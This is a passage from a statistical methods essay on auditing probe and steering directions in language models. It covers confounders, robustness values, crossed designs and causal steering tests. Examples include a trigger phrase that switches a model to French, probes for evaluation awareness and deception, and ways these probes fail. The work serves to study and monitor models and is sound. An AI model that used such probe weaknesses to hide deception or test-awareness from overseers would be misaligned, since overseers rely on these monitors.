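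A probe for the obvious concept can also miss a signal that affects a model's behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches to French after a trigger phrase. Between layers 17 and 26, probes trained to tell French from English could not detect the trigger's signal, although ablation showed that it was causally present. The researchers suspected that the signal was orthogonal to the ordinary French direction, but they could not confirm this because that direction is poorly defined in most of those layers.

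Even the narrower claim that this direction does not track this concept is often premature. With 40 texts and two covariates, an estimate of zero has a 95% interval from −.32 to .32. The adjustment may also have removed the concept along with the nuisance. This was unavoidable when Sahoo and colleagues regressed out a dataset label identical to the concept label.

Another possibility is that the concept barely varies in the audited texts. Suppose an auditor repeats the constructed example on replies where the part of the label not predicted by length and formatting has a quarter of its former spread. The direction and its dependence on the concept stay the same, but the partial correlation falls from .50 to .14.

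Low variation in awareness probably contributed to the weak correlations that Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built a direction for evaluation awareness from 16 pairs of prompts and used it to score 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. GPT-5.4 then rated, from 0 to 3, how far each model's replies showed awareness of a test. Across six models and all layers, the rank correlation between direction score and rating stayed below .19 in absolute value. In four of the models, the highest correlation was no better than that of random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's ratings were zero, and every prompt came from a test, so awareness varied little.

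Adding the direction to the activations nonetheless changed what some models wrote. The average rating rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular and many replies were empty. The largest vectors that Heidari and colleagues added were as long as a typical activation, and vectors that large can disturb a model in many ways, so the effect should be compared with that of random vectors of equal length. If the effect is specific to the direction, it is a clear case of influence without correlation.

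A null result is stronger evidence when the label varies widely, the covariates don't remove variation in the concept itself, and the sample is large. With 400 texts, an estimate of zero rules out partial correlations beyond about .10 in either direction. The auditor can then say that this score has at most a weak linear association with this label in texts of this kind.

### How strong an unlisted nuisance would have to be

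An auditor cannot prove that a list of covariates is complete, but can calculate how strongly a missing one would have to correlate with score and label to account for the association between them. Suppose *V* is an unlisted nuisance variable and all correlations are adjusted for length and formatting. Adding *V* to the regression subtracts the product of its correlations with score and label from the .50 correlation between the two. The association vanishes if that product is .50, for example if *V* correlates with each at .71, or with one at .90 and the other at .56.

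Kenneth Frank proposed this product as a measure of a confounder's impact in 2000. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, point out that it gives a single threshold only for reducing the association to exactly zero. To halve the label's regression weight, the product has to be

.25 + .25*r*²

where *r* is the correlation of *V* with the label. This is .27 if *r* is .30 and .41 if *r* is .80, so two nuisances with the same product can do different amounts of damage.

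Cinelli and Hazlett describe the missing variable by two shares of variance instead. One is the share of the label's variance that *V* explains after the listed covariates. The other is the share of the score's variance that it explains after the listed covariates and the label. The proportion of the label's weight that *V* accounts for is then

relative bias = √[share of score × share of label / (1 − share of label)] / *f*

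Here *f*² is the variance that only the label explains, divided by the variance that no predictor explains. In the example it is .187 / .556, or .336, so *f* is .58.

Their *robustness value* is the size that both shares must reach for the bias to cancel the whole weight:

RV = ½ [√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²]

This gives .44 for the example, so a nuisance that explains less than 44% of what remains in the label and less than 44% of what remains in the score cannot account for the association. This agrees with the rule about products, since a nuisance exactly at the limit correlates with the label at .66 and with the score, before adjustment for the label, at .76, for a product of .50.

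A nuisance can make the association statistically insignificant without cancelling it. With 400 texts, shares of .38 are enough, and with 40 texts, shares of .21. Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which *V* explains everything left in the score. To cancel the association, *V* would then have to explain 25% of what remains in the label, which is the squared partial correlation.

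Whether .44 is reassuring depends on the texts, and Cinelli and Hazlett refuse to set a universal threshold. They suggest comparing the missing variable with measured ones, which they call *benchmarking*. The table applies their bounds to the example:

| Unlisted nuisance as strong as | Share of label | Share of score | Label's weight, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlisted nuisance | 0 | 0 | .47 |
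| Length, given formatting | .05 | .04 | .44 |
| Length and formatting together | .19 | .22 | .28 |
| Twice length and formatting together | .39 | .49 | .02 |

The second row is falsely reassuring because length looks weak once formatting is in the regression. The comparison with length and formatting together is less reassuring, since an omitted variable twice as strong as the two combined could remove almost the entire association. Topic or genre could plausibly be that strong in a set of replies where it varies freely.

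The bounds are larger than the shares one would read directly off the measured covariates, because conditioning on the treatment can make a measured covariate look less important than it is. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and two equally strong confounders, one measured and one unmeasured. The regression estimated an effect of .50. A direct comparison with the measured confounder suggested that a similar one would reduce the estimate to .31, while the formal bound correctly reduced it to zero.

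Benchmarking is limited because it considers only the part of the missing variable that the listed covariates do not predict, and a nuisance such as genre will usually correlate with length. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier sensitivity methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the controls correlate with the omitted variables. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of such expert comparisons as an open problem. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) extends robustness values and benchmarks beyond linear regression to machine-learning adjustment, so an auditor can also report them with double machine learning.

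The ordinary robustness value is too pessimistic when the system prompt supplies the label, which is a common design. Every reply to a given prompt then has the same label, so only nuisances that differ between prompts can confound it. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) corrects for this by dividing *f*² by the share of the score's remaining variance that lies between prompts. If that share were one half, the example's robustness value would rise from .44 to .55. The correction does not account for the precision lost when replies share a prompt.

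### Control by design

Researchers can also choose or write texts so that the nuisance variable is unrelated to the concept. They then don't have to assume a shape for the nuisance variable's effect. But this controls only the properties they think to vary, and new texts can differ in other ways.

Devbunova, whose March 2026 study of evaluation awareness found that a probe mistook reformatted user prompts for tests, crossed context with format. Real test questions came from three benchmarks, and casual test prompts were the opening turns of dialogues from a fourth. Casual user prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and a language model rewrote some of them as test questions. The table gives the percentage of each group that two probes classified as tests:

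| Prompts | Trained on benchmark questions and casual user prompts only | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Averaging over the rows separates the two factors. Benchmark format raised the first probe's rate by 97 percentage points, and test context raised it by 2. For the second probe, format changed the rate by 3 points and context changed it by 96. No regression on the first probe's training data could have separated the factors so well, because format and context coincided in that data.

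It is less clear that the second probe detects whether a prompt is a test. Devbunova matched length in only two of the groups, the benchmark questions and the casual user prompts. The rewritten prompts were slightly longer, and the casual test prompts were shorter. Each group also has its own source, and both groups of user prompts originally came from ShareGPT. A probe could therefore do well by recognising topics that ShareGPT users tend to ask about. Another result supports this explanation, as both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although those prompts are also tests. The crossed design shows convincingly that the first probe relied on format, but it does not show what the second probe relies on.

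Rewriting introduced filled-in answers into some prompts. The first probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests, but the rate rose to 94% or 95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

*Rift*, the June 2026 deception study, changed only the length of the honest prompts, padding them with repeated "Note:" tokens. This closed about a quarter of the gap between lies and honest answers on the study's matrix measure. That measure is only indirectly relevant to direction scores.

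The study also trained linear probes, which are closer to direction scores. A probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in four other languages, even after padding had lengthened the honest prompts from an average of 42.8 tokens to 72.9. Transfer between models was less robust. A probe trained on Qwen and tested on Microsoft's Phi-3 had an AUC of .96 before padding and close to 0 afterwards, meaning that it then ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Removing a length cue would not be expected to reverse the ranking by itself. The filler also shifted Phi-3's activations unusually far, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of the filler.

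Padding also left the role-play wording in the lie prompts. A separate experiment set both lies and honest answers in a game, where the model either bluffed an opponent or helped a teammate. Lies scored higher on the matrix measure in all 24 pairs for a larger Qwen model and all 11 for Phi-3. This is better evidence than the padding experiment because both prompts set up a game, but bluffing and helping differ in more than honesty.

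Matching can also control for unmeasured variables. Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds every property of the question fixed, including the parts of difficulty that the six listed features don't capture. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token confidence and the question features. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the same 48 tokens did so in 75%.

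In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect answer usually reached its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of those cases and in only 52% of the others. Difficulty could not explain the result, but how early an answer reached its conclusion might.

Regression works well on a crossed set of texts because the nuisances that the researcher varied are nearly uncorrelated with the label. Adjusting for leftover differences in length then loses little precision and depends less on the exact curve fitted for length. Devbunova's four groups would have suited such an analysis.

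### Whether the model uses the direction

Regression and matched texts don't change the activations, so they can show that a score carries information about a concept, but not whether the model uses that information to compute its output.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a truth probe for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. The features closest to the probe's direction and those that ranked highest for the model's behaviour overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features common to both lists flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features did change the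 probe's readings, so part of what the probe measured had little to do with the model's outputs.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by building better steering vectors. It restricted probes to the directions in activation space with the most influence on later computation. Across four models, median steering improved by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that, on medical questions, the probe's confidence about a case had a correlation of −.002 with the effect of steering on it, so a high score did not indicate where an intervention would work.

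An intervention can supply the missing evidence. Adding the direction tests whether it can influence the output, and removing it tests whether ordinary behaviour depends on it. Wu and colleagues set out what a convincing steering test needs:

- The direction makes the target concept more likely than a control concept.
- The control concept's direction has the opposite effect, and random directions have neither.
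- The strength is a fraction of the typical activation's length, so that it means the same in every model.
- The researcher chooses the layer and strength on some concepts and tests them on others.

The last requirement made a large difference. At one fixed layer and strength, the share of concepts that passed ranged from 25% to 88% across five Qwen3 models and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. When the layer and strength were chosen using other concepts, 71% to 100% passed.

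The criterion for success matters as much. In *Rift*, adding the deception direction turned all eight honest answers into incoherent text. All eight counted as lies under a rule that scored any answer without the correct word as a lie, but none contained a plausible false answer. Subtracting the direction from a lying model restored the truth in none of eight cases.

A failure to steer a model is also hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, steering by small amounts along a direction that identified the truth perfectly had no effect, but the shifts were at most 8.6% of a typical activation's length. One of the models also never answered truthfully in the tested setting before steering, so for that model the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthful answers.

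Nuisance variables can also confound causal evidence from steering. If a direction contains a length component, adding it may only make replies longer, and a judge who favours long replies will report more of the concept. An auditor should therefore record the length and formatting of the steered replies, and compare the result with steering along a direction for length alone.

### Reporting an audit

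An audit report can fit the main figures and their limits into one paragraph. This model uses the constructed example, as if a sample of 400 replies had reproduced its correlations exactly:

The audit covered 400 replies to 400 different prompts, none of them used to build the direction. The score and the concept label correlated at .60 (95% interval .53 to .66). After linear adjustment for token count and number of formatting marks, the two nuisances specified in the analysis plan, the partial correlation was .50 (.42 to .57). The label alone explained .19 of the variance in the score (.13 to .25), the nuisances alone explained .08, the label and nuisances shared .17, and .56 remained unexplained. The robustness value was .44, or .38 for statistical significance at the 5% level. The audit did not measure topic or sentiment. An unmeasured nuisance as strong as length and formatting together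 could lower the label's standardized weight from .47 to as little as .28, and one twice as strong could remove nearly all of it. If length and formatting are consequences of the concept, the relevant weight is the unadjusted .60. The score predicts the label in replies of this kind better than length and formatting alone do. Whether the score measures the concept itself depends on nuisances the audit did not measure and on the validity of the label. The audit did not alter any activations, so it provides no evidence that the model uses the direction.
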